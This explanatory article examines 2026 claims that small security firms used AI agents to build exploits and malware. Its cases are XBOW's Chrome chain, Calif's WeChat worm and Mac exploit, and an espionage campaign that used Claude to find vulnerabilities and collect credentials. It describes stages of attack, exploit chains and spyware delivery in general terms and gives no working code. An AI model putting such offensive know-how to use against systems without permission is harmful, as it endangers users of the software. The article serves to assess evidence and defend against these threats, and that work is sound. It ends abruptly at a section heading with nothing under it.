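# Reports of Malware Built with AI by Small Companies: How to Check Them and What They Say About Cyber Risk

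## What does it mean to say that a small company built malware with AI in days?

Malware is software made to act on a device against its owner's interests. Criminals use it to steal money or hold files to ransom, and governments use it to spy. A legal industry also writes break-in tools, mostly to show customers where their defences are weak. Getting into an up-to-date phone or web browser has long taken specialists months. In 2026 several small companies and research groups reported using AI to build working tools for this in days. XBOW, which sells security testing, announced in October that its researchers had used AI to put together an attack on Google's Chrome browser in six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026).

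Reports like this can help us judge who can attack whom, and how cheaply, but they are easy to misread. Each term in "small company builds malware with AI in days" can mean many different things, so the phrase could describe either an alarming event or a fairly dull one.

### The vocabulary

An app that poses as a torch but secretly copies the phone owner's messages to a stranger is malware. It does nothing until it runs on a phone, and few people knowingly install spyware on their own phones. An infection tool is software that gets malware running on someone else's device without permission, such as a malicious web page that installs the torch app on any phone that opens it.

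People sell malware separately from the tools that get it onto a victim's device. In February 2026, a spyware kit called ZeroDayRAT went on sale through the messaging service Telegram. It offers live camera feeds, a record of everything the victim types, and theft from bank accounts. Although its name suggests an infection tool, buyers have to find their own way to get the program onto the victim's phone. "Distribution is on the attacker," Daniel Kelley of the phone-security firm iVerify told SecurityWeek. Headlines often blur this distinction. Schneier on Security's blog post *DarkSword Malware* (2026) is about a tool for breaking into iPhones, and the Google researchers it quotes describe various customers using that tool to deliver their own malware.

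A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. For example, a banking app might skip the password check whenever the phone's clock reads 29 February. NIST, the US standards agency, also counts weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls, such as a help desk resetting passwords without checking who is calling, but here the word means only a flaw in software. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to do something the software should not allow. In the banking example, it would be a short program that sets the clock to 29 February and opens someone else's account.

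One exploit rarely gives an attacker control of a device, because modern browsers and phones have several layers of defense. Attackers therefore use an exploit chain, which is several exploits run in sequence. Chrome, for example, runs the code of web pages inside two nested sandboxes, which separate a hacked page from the rest of the computer, and XBOW needed three bugs to get through both. Specialists call a chain that breaks every layer a full chain. The DarkSword chain uses six vulnerabilities.

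A vulnerability is a zero-day if no fix exists when somebody uses it. Once a fix is out, the flaw is an n-day, and it still works against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Chrome, for example, downloads updates by itself but applies them only after a restart, so someone who never closes the browser can remain vulnerable to an n-day that Google has already fixed. A report of an attack that uses a zero-day is more impressive, because with an n-day somebody else has already found the flaw. In May 2026, Google reported the first case of hackers using AI to discover and exploit a zero-day, which Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* treats as a pivotal moment.

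A proof of concept is a demonstration that an attack works under chosen conditions, not a tool ready for use on real targets. The custom is to make the victim's computer open its calculator, a harmless program, to show that the attacker could have started any other program. XBOW did this in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026), which shows a web page launching Calculator from Chrome.

Some of the chosen conditions are much easier than others. In early 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, described an exploit that Claude had written for a browser bug. The exploit worked only in a test environment where the testers had removed some of a modern browser's protections. DarkSword, by contrast, has been used "in the wild", meaning that researchers have seen it used on real victims. Since at least November 2025, Google has seen several commercial surveillance vendors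 and suspected state groups use it against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine.

An AI agent is a language model that runs programs and acts over many steps towards a goal. While a chatbot explains how to repair a spreadsheet, an agent opens the spreadsheet, changes the formula, checks the total and tries something else if the total is still wrong. By late 2026 the best agents regularly finish programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a full day or longer. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, wrote in January that even its updated test set held relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) describes a model that built five working exploit chains in laboratory tests, using flaws that the software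 makers have since patched.

### From a flaw to a harm

None of these things hurts anyone by itself. Between a flaw in a program and an injured person or an empty bank account lie roughly six stages:

1. Finding the flaw. Someone discovers a vulnerability in software that the target uses.
2. Writing the exploit. Someone turns that flaw, and often several more, into code that works reliably.
3. Adding the malware. An exploit only opens the device. Other software has to copy the messages, switch on the microphone or lock the files.
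4. Reaching the target. The right person has to open the page or the message, on a device with the right version of the software.
5. Staying unnoticed. Many computers run antivirus software, which CISA's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary, describes as a program that monitors a computer or network for malicious code. Larger organisations also have staff who watch for odd behaviour.
6. Profiting or spying. Stolen files are worth nothing until somebody sells them, reads them or collects a ransom for them.

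Attackers skip stages when they can. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a break-in that the security firm Huntress investigated in June. The intruder logged in with stolen credentials and so did not need to exploit a flaw. The intruder then ran a script, evidently written by AI, to map the network and list its users, and took the data out with ordinary cloud tools. "Hacker uses AI malware in real attack" would be a fair headline, but the malware was one step in the middle of an operation that would have looked familiar ten years ago.

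A company's announcement usually covers one or two stages of an attack, and readers tend to assume that the other stages were done too. AI can do more than one or two stages. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, the attackers had Claude inspect the victims' systems, pick out the most valuable databases, test for vulnerabilities, write exploit code and collect usernames and passwords. Google likewise reports attackers using AI in several phases, from researching targets to writing exploits and malware. So in principle, AI could be used at any stage.

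XBOW's report covers the first two stages. Its chain ended by opening a calculator, and the company says nobody used the bugs against Chrome users. Google paid it $250,000 through a bug bounty, a payment by a software maker to someone who reports a vulnerability. ZeroDayRAT is at stage three. Stage four, delivery, can be a separate business. Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, reports that the Israeli spyware company Candiru allegedly hired Discover-Tech, a firm that presented itself as an advertising business, to deliver its spyware by showing infectious ads to chosen people. The ads infected devices used by at least 45 journalists at Al Jazeera.

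Building malware is different from getting it to run on somebody's machine. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a large cybersecurity vendor, examined 405 malware samples with links to AI and found that 12, about 3%, had reached computers in real use. That ratio alone doesn't show whether AI-written malware does worse than malware written by hand.

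Speeding up one stage therefore shortens the whole operation only so much. Suppose an operation needs eight months for the exploit chain and four months for everything else. If AI cuts the eight months to a week, the operation still takes a little over four months. That is a big drop from twelve months, but it doesn't mean that attacks now take a week. The limit matters less for attackers who can buy the missing stages, as Candiru allegedly did, or who already have every other stage in place and were only waiting for the exploit.

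### Four claims in one headline

The typical headline also combines four claims: the tool works, AI did the work, the work took the stated time, and the company is small and ordinary. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

Whether a tool works depends on the target. Claude's early-2026 exploit worked in a browser without some of its usual protections. XBOW's chain worked against a version of Chrome with its protections in place, and Google confirmed the bugs. Both companies could truthfully write "working exploit", but only XBOW's would have been useful to an attacker.

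"AI did the work" can mean that a programmer accepted some suggestions, or that an agent ran unattended for a week. Most cases fall in between. At XBOW, the agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas and wrote the first drafts of the exploit, while researchers picked the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which pieces to combine. It is accurate to say that this exploit was built with AI, but "built by AI" would overstate the agents' part.

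The stated time depends on when the count begins. XBOW's six days ran from 2 to 7 August 2026, after months of preparation that included two months producing a first full chain. The six days are a guide to how fast this team can produce its next chain, while the months are a better guide to how fast a newcomer could produce a first one, assuming the newcomer is as good as XBOW.

The company's size gets the least attention but probably matters most. If any small group of ordinary programmers can now break into a phone, there are many more potential attackers. If it still takes experts, AI has made a fairly small group faster, which is also a problem but a different one. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells defences, looked at how attackers use AI and concluded that what they get out of it depends largely on their skill. Unskilled people produced tools that ran but did little,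 and couldn't improve them, while skilled people built highly effective platforms for breaking in. Google, in the same report on attackers' use of AI, wrote that AI tools lower the barrier to developing sophisticated exploits. Both can be right, since developing these exploits may be easier than before but still far beyond the average person's ability.

### Who makes these claims, and what "start-up" means

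A start-up can have a large budget and expert staff. XBOW has raised more than $270 million in total, at a valuation above $1 billion, according to SecurityWeek's *Autonomous Offensive Security Firm XBOW Raises $35 Million*, and Pulse 2.0's *XBOW* puts its staff at more than 250. It is small compared with Google but not with a criminal gang, and its staff are not typical programmers. Goldman (2026), in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*, reports that RunSybil, a younger company, raised $40 million in a round led by the investment firm Khosla Ventures. When a firm like this finishes something in a week, it draws on years of expertise and a bigger budget than most attackers have.

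XBOW and RunSybil sell security testing. They attack a customer's systems with the customer's permission and report what they got into. Fortune (2026) reports that such a mock attack used to cost about $30,000 and take two weeks, in an article on a similar company, a New York firm called A with $37 million in funding. These firms use AI agents to test faster or continuously, and XBOW (2026) calls its product an "Autonomous Hacker". A successful break-in therefore demonstrates the product.

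Companies that sell defences, such as Palo Alto Networks, Huntress and Cisco, mostly report on other people's malware. They see real attacks because their software and staff monitor customers' networks. Their evidence is better for judging what criminals do than what the best-equipped team could do.

University groups and their spin-off companies tend to make prototypes. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a prototype that spreads from machine to machine and learns as it goes. Its makers present it as a way to help the world prepare for such malware. A prototype like this can show that something is possible well before anyone has made it practical.

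Commercial spyware firms sell break-in tools and malware, largely to governments. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Lawfare that the word "spyware" is itself in some dispute. The trade is large. The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* gives the Atlantic Council's count of 561 entities in 46 countries, including investors, suppliers and individuals as well as vendors. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) also includes intermediaries, and notes that some of these businesses offer legitimate security research and defence too, so the line between them and the testing companies is not always clear.

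Here too, a "start-up" can be a group of veterans. Radiant Research Labs, the subject of Euronews' *Israeli startup builds zero-click spy tools for Western intelligence agencies* (2026), has founders from Israeli army intelligence and makes tools that infect a device without its owner tapping anything. Firms like Radiant have good reason to keep their methods secret, since their products stop working once a software maker learns of the flaw they use and fixes it. Public evidence of what small companies can build with AI therefore comes mostly from companies that benefit from publishing.

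## What have small companies claimed, and what did they publish?

On 8 September 2026, Calif, a small security firm in Palo Alto, California, released a video of a worm that takes over WeChat accounts by calling them. A worm is malware that copies itself from one device to the next without anyone's help. Calif reports in *WeWorm* (2026) that its team, working with AI, took about two days to find the flaw and write a first exploit, and one more week to build the worm.

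Calif had made a similar claim about Apple's Macs in May, and XBOW followed with its Chrome chain in October. The three claims differ a lot in what the attacker gains and how much an outsider can look up.

### A worm that spreads by phone call

More than a billion people use WeChat, most of them in China. They use it to send messages, pay for things, hail taxis and deal with government offices (Zorz, 2026, *"Zero-click" WeChat worm could hijack accounts and spread via a single call*). Someone who controls a WeChat account can therefore do a lot of damage without access to the rest of the phone.

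Calif filmed a demonstration of its worm on three phones. An Android phone called an iPhone and took over its WeChat while the iPhone was still ringing. The iPhone then called a second Android phone and took that one over in the same way. The attack is zero-click, meaning the victim doesn't have to tap or answer anything. Declining the call stops the attack, but the attacker can call again when the victim is asleep.

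The worm takes over the victim's WeChat account, but not the whole phone. *Researchers Build WeChat Zero-Click Worm Hijacking Phones via Calls* (Poireault, 2026) opens by describing a tool that can hack Android and iOS phones, which many readers will take to mean everything on them. Calif demonstrated reading and sending messages, making calls and acting as the victim inside WeChat. The firm says an attacker could take over the whole device by adding other bugs, which it has reported and is helping to fix, but its three-phone demonstration didn't include that step.

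The attacker must also be on the victim's friend list, so Calif's test accounts must have been contacts of one another. Calif calls this requirement "not much of a barrier", because an attacker can hijack a friend's account first. That is convincing once the worm is spreading, since each new victim is already on other people's friend lists. But the attacker still needs a first account that somebody has befriended.

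Calif writes that the worm could have reached over a billion phones or accounts, and Zorz that it could have reached millions of devices within hours. Nobody measured how far it would spread, and the demonstration had only two hops. Zorz's estimate is not unreasonable, because if the number of hijacked accounts doubled every ten minutes, it would pass a million after 20 doublings, or three hours and 20 minutes. A real outbreak would slow down as friends' contact lists overlapped and people declined calls. Tencent, which owns WeChat, could also have intervened. It did eventually block the exploit on its own servers, which protected users who had not updated the app. The demonstration doesn't show whether Tencent's engineers could have stopped the worm before it spread widely.

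WeWorm covers more of the six stages from a flaw to a harm than most such reports do. Calif found the flaw, wrote the exploit, added software that uses the hijacked account, and built in much of the delivery, since the worm picks its next victims from the last victim's contacts. Calif didn't try to hide the worm from a company that was looking for it, or to make money from it.

#### Two days, nine days or 19 days

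Calif wrote that finding the flaw and writing the first exploit took two days. Journalists reported this differently. ChinaTechNews' *AI-Built "WeWorm" Threat Exposed as Tencent Patches WeChat Vulnerability* (2026) gives two days as the time taken to find the flaw, while Poireault gives it as the time taken to write the exploits.

Calif also published a timeline, and it is longer than either version:

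- Some time in July, the AI found the bug.
- On 23 July, Calif's engineers became aware of it. They reported it to Tencent the next day.
- From 25 to 28 July, the researchers' WeChat accounts were under a ban.
- On 30 July, they finished the first Android exploit, and on 2 August the iPhone one.
- On 11 August, they finished the polished worm.

The worm was finished 19 days after the engineers noticed the bug. Calif's figure of nine days could still be honest if it counted only the days its team worked, and the ban would account for part of the gap. But the starting point is unclear, because the AI had evidently found the bug before anyone on the team noticed, and Calif doesn't say when that happened or how long the search had been running.

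#### Which AI, and whose skill

Poireault reports that Calif used both closed models from leading US companies and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Calif declined to name the models, and its description leaves open which kind did the hard parts. This matters because a company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, while nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Controls at the big AI companies would do little to stop more malware like WeWorm if open-weight models did the hard parts, but could still matter a lot if those models only handled routine tasks.

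The AI helped to build WeWorm, but Calif doesn't describe it as part of the worm. The prototype in Mogensen's article differs because it learns as it spreads between machines. As far as Calif has described it, WeWorm uses one flaw in one app, so it stopped working when Tencent fixed that flaw. A worm that can look for new ways in would be harder to stop with a single fix.

Calif says that AI "can already do most of the work here", and that its team decided what to target and how to test it safely. It also warns that AI is putting such capabilities "in the hands of less skilled actors". The demonstration is weak evidence for that warning, because Calif's people are highly skilled. The company's staff page lists "60 people and counting". Its chief, Thai Duong, worked on security and cryptography at Google for twelve years. Bruce Dang analysed Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear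 programme, and later spent years at Apple. Dion Blazakis co-wrote a handbook on hacking iPhones and broke into one at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2011. Michał Zalewski wrote afl-fuzz, a well-known program for finding bugs automatically.

If AI did most of the work, a weaker team with the same models might make some progress. It might also choose a hopeless target, or miss the one good lead among the many the AI produced. Finding out would require giving the models to a weaker team, which Calif didn't do.

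#### What Tencent confirmed, and what Calif kept back

Calif published videos, the timeline and the general type of flaw, but is keeping the technical details for a conference talk. For now, nobody outside Calif and Tencent can rebuild the exploit from what Calif released.

Calif says that Tencent released new versions of the app on 21 August that blocked the exploit, and that by 28 August it had protected all users through its servers. Calif handed over its full analysis and working exploits on 3 September, and the next day Tencent confirmed that an attacker could use the flaw to run commands remotely. ChinaTechNews reports that Tencent confirmed the investigation and the fix, and that neither Tencent nor researchers found evidence that anyone had used the exploit against real users. These confirmations cover the flaw but not the nine days or the share of the work that AI did.

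Most of the press coverage retells Calif's page. *US firm alerts WeChat to AI hacking tool* (Capelouto, 2026) relays The New York Times' report that Tencent had fixed the issue, and adds that experts saw shared worries about safety as a good starting point for talks between the United States and China. ChinaTechNews reports that when reporters asked about the worm, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she wasn't familiar with the company's situation.

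Calif reported the bug on 24 July, before it had an exploit, and then built the worm. From 11 August until Tencent released its first fixed versions ten days later, a company of some 60 people held a finished worm for an unpatched app with over a billion users. Calif doesn't dwell on this, but it does warn that a lab accident, or someone taking a half-finished version, could release such a worm. It compares this with WannaCry, the 2017 worm that hit hospitals.

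The worm was apparently not needed to get the flaw fixed, since Tencent fixed it before receiving the exploits. Calif says it published to raise public awareness, and a video of phones hijacking one another does that far better than a bug report. Whether that was worth the risk depends on how well Calif guarded the code, and Calif doesn't say.

### A Mac exploit in about five days

Calif's earlier claim involves a harder target and a smaller part of an attack. In May 2026, its researchers went to Apple's headquarters to deliver a printed report on what Calif calls the first public exploit of its kind to work on a Mac despite Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE).

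MIE is a defence that Apple built partly into its chips. Many of the worst attacks on phones and computers work by corrupting memory, which means getting a program to read or write data where it shouldn't. MIE is meant to catch this as it happens. Apple spent five years on it, and Calif says Apple's research found that MIE disrupts every publicly known exploit chain against modern iPhones, including DarkSword. Getting past MIE on a Mac is therefore a much stronger result than getting past the defences of an old laptop. But Calif demonstrated its attack on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip, which doesn't show that the same attack would work on an iPhone.

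The exploit also requires access to an ordinary user account on the Mac. It gives whoever has that access complete control of the machine, which is called privilege escalation. An office worker could use it to take over a computer that the IT department had locked down, but a remote attacker would first need another exploit, or a trick, to get a program running on the Mac. The exploit therefore can't infect a Mac by itself, though it could be one part of an exploit chain that does.

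The timing is easier to follow than WeWorm's. Dang found the bugs on 25 April, Blazakis joined the company on 27 April, their colleague Josh Maine built the tooling, and Calif had a working exploit by 1 May, six days after Dang's discovery. *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) later gave the time from finding the bugs to a polished exploit as about five days. That small difference matters less than the fact that one member of the team had won a prize 15 years earlier for hacking an iPhone.

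The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then sharing with technology companies such as Apple through the Project Glasswing programme (MacRumors, *Apple Alerted to macOS Security Vulnerability Uncovered With AI Tool*, 2026). MacRumors, relaying The Wall Street Journal, says that the researchers used the model to write code linking the two bugs. Calif describes a more even partnership, in which Mythos Preview helped to identify the bugs and assisted throughout. Calif says the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types, but that getting round a brand-new defence on its own was harder, and "this is where human expertise comes in".

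Calif says it partly wanted to test what the best models could do when paired with experts. This is in slight tension with the September warning about less skilled attackers. Both can be true, since MIE is probably harder to get past than whatever protected WeChat, and Calif may have had better models by the summer. But the Mac case is evidence that expert skill still mattered a lot against hard targets in the spring of 2026.

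Calif published the Mac work in steps. In May, it released a video and an account of the week, but held back the details. On 27 July, after Apple had shipped fixes in macOS 26.6, Blazakis and colleagues described the two bugs. They challenged anyone, human or AI, to build an exploit from them before Calif presented its own at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Because the fixes were already out, the challenge put at risk only people who hadn't updated their Macs. It was also an unusually good way to invite scrutiny, because outsiders could try to repeat the hardest part of the work. But they would start with the bugs already identified, so even a quick success wouldn't show how long it takes to find them.

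Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.5* credits "Calif.io in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" for a flaw in the core of the operating system. This is a different bug from the two that Blazakis and colleagues name, with a different public identifier, so the credit does not confirm their exploit. Apple says the bug lets an app crash the computer. The credit does show that Apple accepted at least one bug that Calif found with Claude's help. Blazakis and colleagues say they had reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple since March.

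### Three Chrome bugs and a $250,000 reward

XBOW's chain goes further than the Mac exploit because it starts outside the computer, with a web page, and ends with the attacker's code running on Windows. Unlike WeWorm, it doesn't spread by itself.

XBOW used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Of the three cases, this one shows most clearly that the company didn't need early access to a secret model. A criminal group might be able to use the same model, though it would also have to get past whatever safeguards OpenAI applied to customers it didn't trust.

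The $250,000 in The Hacker News' headline is the reward Google paid. That is the most Google offers for a single report, so it doesn't measure what a spyware firm would have paid for the same chain. XBOW's AI use over the six days cost about $40,000, by the company's count from its usage logs.

One researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, built the winning chain with the agents. He wrote that before language models, a full chain for Chrome would have taken a team of four about six to nine months, or 24 to 36 person-months. XBOW had been preparing since January, when it set itself the challenge at a staff meeting.

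The attempt nearly failed because one version of the chain relied on a bug that Google already knew about. The Hacker News reports that XBOW had built the exploit in swappable parts with backups ready, so it replaced the part and carried on. A newcomer who had found only three bugs would have been stuck. One thing XBOW probably gained from its earlier months was a way of working that could withstand such setbacks.

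Outsiders can look up more about this case than about either of Calif's. XBOW published an announcement and a technical write-up, and Google has fixed all three bugs. Google's release notes credit Dolan-Gavitt with two of them, which it fixed on 25 August and 3 September. The third has no public identifier that anyone can confirm. XBOW's announcement gives it a number, but The Hacker News found that both Google and XBOW's own write-up use that number for another bug in the chain. This looks like a clerical error, and Google's payment for a full chain is a good reason not to treat it as evidence against XBOW's claim.

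### The claims side by side

| | Calif, WeWorm | Calif, Mac exploit | XBOW, Chrome chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | September 2026 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
| Company size | 60 people | 60 people | More than 250 people and over $270 million raised |
| Model | Unnamed mix of open-weight and closed models | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Stated time | About two days for the bug and first exploit, then a week for the worm | About five days | Six days, after months of preparation |
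| What worked | Taking over an account by calling it, then calling the next victim | Going from an ordinary user account to full control | Running code on the computer when the user loads a web page |
| Target | WeChat on two Android phones and an iPhone, one of them the attacker's | A Mac with an M5 chip and MIE switched on | Chrome on Windows |
| What the company published | Videos, a timeline and the general type of flaw | A video and an account in May, the two bugs in July | An announcement and a technical write-up |
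| Who confirmed it | Tencent confirmed the flaw, by Calif's account | Apple shipped fixes, by Calif's account | Google confirmed the bugs and paid the reward |

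## How can an outsider check that the tool works?

Few outsiders can test a claim like Calif's or XBOW's by running the attack themselves. The company usually keeps its code secret until the software maker has fixed the flaw, and most readers couldn't run the code safely. So outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes and what other people confirm, which can be anything from a sentence in a press release to spyware that investigators recovered from a journalist's computer.

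### Seven kinds of evidence

The table runs from the weakest kind of evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A statement to the press | A rumour with nobody behind it | Whether the tool exists |
| A video | A company with nothing to show, unless it faked the footage | The target's settings, the failed attempts and everything off screen |
| A technical report | A claim too vague for experts to examine | Whether the code works as described |
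| A fix that credits the finder | An imaginary flaw | Whether anyone turned the flaw into a working attack |
| A bounty | A finding that falls short of the software maker's conditions for payment | Whether the attack works outside those conditions |
| Reproduction by an independent party | A faked result, or one that only the company can get | Whether the attack would succeed against real targets |
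| A sample recovered from a victim and analysed | A tool that exists only in a laboratory | How many other victims there are, and often who is responsible |

A firm with named staff and large customers has some reason to be careful about what it tells the press, because a false statement could damage its reputation if discovered, while an anonymous seller on Telegram has almost no reputation to protect.

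A video is better evidence, but viewers tend to believe more than it shows. In September 2026, a group of pro-Iranian online personas called MrHex claimed to have attacked industrial sites in the United States. According to DomainTools' *MrHex*, the group's footage points to real access to at least one control panel for petroleum equipment, but the claims of explosions and contamination remain unverified. Calif's film of three phones has similar limits. Someone could stage it with phones prepared in advance, and even an honest film doesn't show how many takes it needed. A hoax is very unlikely, mainly because Tencent confirmed the flaw.

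A technical report lists the flaw, the software version and the steps to reproduce it, so experts can test the claim, and a false report can embarrass the company as soon as someone tries the steps. Some checks only require comparing the report with another public record. The Hacker News noticed the wrong bug number in XBOW's announcement this way. But language models can now write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist, so length and jargon are weak evidence until someone has tried the steps.

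A fix is harder to fake, because the software maker has to find the flaw in its own code before repairing it and has no obvious reason to credit anyone for a bug that doesn't exist. The credit also has to be for the right bug. Apple's credit to Calif and Claude, for instance, is for one that isn't part of the Mac exploit. Even a credit for the right bug is evidence only of the flaw, not of a working exploit, since software makers fix many flaws that nobody ever manages to exploit.

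A bounty's value as evidence depends on what the software maker paid for. Many programmes pay far more for a working exploit than for a flaw alone, so a small payment may be no better as evidence than a fix. Google paid XBOW its top reward for a full exploit chain, and it probably would not have done so without good evidence that the chain worked.

An independent reproduction is stronger evidence still, especially if the testers use their own device and choose the settings. To avoid putting anyone else at risk, they can wait for the fix and then install the old version of the software on a spare machine. Running the company's own code shows them whether the tool works, and rebuilding it from a written description, as Calif invited people to do with its Mac bugs, also shows them whether others could make it. A large bounty from the software maker can be almost as good as a reproduction, because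 the software maker's engineers are often the first people outside the company to run an exploit.

The strongest evidence is a sample of the tool from a victim's device, because it shows that someone successfully attacked a real person with it. A law-abiding company won't have such a sample of its own tool, since it doesn't attack people without permission. The best evidence XBOW or Calif could offer is a reproduction, so it would be unfair to treat the lack of victims as a mark against them.

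An exploit runs the same way whoever wrote it, so none of this evidence shows how much of the work AI did.

### What investigators can prove about real attacks

People who investigate commercial spyware have a lot of practice gathering the strongest kind of evidence. Two cases from late 2026 are useful standards of proof, though neither is evidence about malware built with AI.

#### Spyware delivered through ads

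In October 2026, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published an investigation of Discover-Tech, the firm that Candiru allegedly hired to deliver its spyware through online ads. *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) concludes "with high confidence" that attackers infected devices at Al Jazeera through such ads.

Al Jazeera gave the researchers its network logs, which record the servers that its devices contacted. *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack* (Rijo, 2026) describes a recurring sequence in the logs, in which a device contacted Discover-Tech, then a Candiru server that checks devices, and then one that sends commands to the spyware. The researchers also recovered a file from a compromised Windows computer. The file contained the addresses of command servers that matched the technical fingerprint Citizen Lab uses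 to recognise Candiru's servers. *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the researchers compared the file with a Candiru attack they had captured in 2021.

The logs and the file are much stronger evidence together than apart. The logs show that a device contacted a server, but an outsider needs the file to see what ran on the device afterwards. The file alone doesn't show how it got there. Confiant, an ad security company, investigated in parallel, so the case against Discover-Tech doesn't rest on one team's work.

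Google ended Discover-Tech's access to its ad exchanges, and the industry group IAB Europe removed the firm from its list of vendors. Google's decision is some further support because Google can check its own records, but a company might also drop a partner just to avoid bad publicity. Discover-Tech and Candiru didn't answer Citizen Lab's questions by its deadline, which is not much evidence either way.

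Some of Citizen Lab's conclusions rest on less evidence, and Rijo separates what it documented from what it inferred. Citizen Lab inferred that particular accounts on Discover-Tech's platform belonged to Candiru, and that Discover-Tech's main purpose was to connect spyware companies with the ad industry. It marks such points with words like "appears". Claims about AI-built malware would be easier to judge if companies also marked their inferences, for example by separating what their exploit did in a test from what they think a criminal could do with it.

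#### Forty-five targets

Attackers targeted at least 45 Al Jazeera devices in 2024 and 2025, but EconoTimes points out that this is not a count of confirmed infections. Some attacks may have failed, the operators may have decided not to go ahead, or the traces may have disappeared before anyone looked.

Many readers will have seen reports that go further than the evidence. Smalley wrote that Discover-Tech used ads to infect devices used by at least 45 journalists. Rijo opens by saying that the ads delivered spyware to at least 45 devices, but is careful about the evidence later on. The headline of the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (2026) refers only to targeting.

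Citizen Lab also examined nearly 4 billion ad records and found Discover-Tech's ads on nearly 200,000 websites and apps. These much larger numbers are just as easy to misread. EconoTimes notes that they describe how far the ads reached, and that most people who received the ads were not selected for attack.

Another Citizen Lab case shows how investigators can confirm that a targeted phone was infected. Apple had warned a member of Serbia's student protest movement that someone was targeting them with spyware. The warning was a good reason to examine the phone, but it didn't show that the attack had succeeded. *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) confirms the infection from traces on the iPhone dating from December 2025 and January 2026. The spyware was Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group.

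#### Spyware in the App Store

*UltraMob* (30 November 2026), by the Italian association Osservatorio Nessuno, analyzes previously unknown spyware for Android phones and iPhones. The group downloaded one Android sample from a website imitating the support page of Very Mobile, an Italian phone company. It found the iPhone version in Apple's App Store, where it posed as a tool for checking mobile reception. The group then took the software apart to see what it did.

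A sample found on a website is slightly weaker evidence than one from a victim's device, because it doesn't show that anyone installed the spyware. But the site was live and aimed at a real phone company's customers, so somebody was evidently trying to infect people.

The iPhone app also shows how a check can miss spyware. Its spying functions stayed off until someone completed extra set-up steps, so a tester who simply installed the app and watched it would probably have seen nothing wrong. Likewise, one outsider's failure to reproduce an exploit is only weak evidence that the exploit doesn't work, since the outsider may have had the wrong version or a different setting.

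Osservatorio Nessuno links some of the servers behind UltraMob to an Italian company, Robco SpA. That link and the analysis of the app rest on different evidence, so one could be wrong even if the other is right. The group also describes one of the fake websites, which offered lottery prizes, as heavily AI-generated. That description applies to the website used to lure victims, not to the spyware, but a hurried reporter could turn it into "AI-built spyware".

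Outsiders can rarely check whether investigations like these were right, but a leak from Intellexa, which makes the Predator spyware, made this possible. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) reports that the company's internal files confirm earlier research by Citizen Lab, Google and the security firm Recorded Future. Amnesty had also investigated Intellexa, so it had an interest in finding that such research was right. The files are still a good sign that careful outsiders can work out what a secretive company's tools do.

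### Why honest companies keep the details back

Secrecy about an exploit hardly helps an outsider tell an honest company from a dishonest one, because a company that had faked its result would also withhold the details and give the same reasons. What the company offers instead of those details matters more. An honest company can have good reasons for secrecy. Publishing a working exploit before there is a fix gives it to every criminal who can copy it. Even after the fix is out, the company may have good reason to wait, since the exploit still works as an n-day, against systems that haven't been patched. Secrecy also protects methods that the company sells.

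#### Confidential review

A company can show everything to a reviewer in confidence, and the reviewer can then confirm the result in public. The maker of the targeted software is the natural reviewer, because its engineers know the product and need the details anyway to fix the flaw. It would also rather not announce that somebody broke in, so its confirmation is convincing, especially if it publishes the confirmation itself. Calif's account is the main source for how Tencent and Apple assessed its exploits, so a fuller statement from either would help.

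Such confirmations are often only a line long. They would be more useful if each one stated which version the exploit ran against, whether the usual protections were on, and how often it succeeded in, say, 20 attempts. None of these details would help an attacker much.

A government institute could do the same job with no product to protect, and it could apply one standard to every company. But the public would have to trust the institute's findings without checking them. Some governments also keep vulnerabilities secret so that their own spies can use them, so a company has good reason to tell the software maker first.

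#### Publishing a hash

A company can also publish a cryptographic hash to commit publicly to a result it isn't ready to reveal. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. The same file always gives the same string, but in practice nobody can recover the file from the string or make a different file that matches it.

Suppose a company finishes an exploit on 30 July and posts the hash of the file that day. Attackers can't reconstruct the exploit from the hash. In October, after the vulnerability is fixed, the company releases the file. Anyone can then compute the file's hash, see that it matches the posted one, and conclude that the company had this exact file on 30 July.

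The method has some pitfalls:

- The hash has to appear somewhere with a date that the company can't alter.
- The file needs some random text in it. If it held only a short phrase such as "flaw in the calling feature", other people could hash their own guesses until one matched.
- The company should eventually release every file whose hash it posted. Otherwise it could post hashes of a hundred guesses about where the flaws are, and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right.

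The hash is no evidence that the exploit works until the company releases the file. Even then, it shows when the company had the exploit but not when the company started work on it.

### Who gains from a dramatic report

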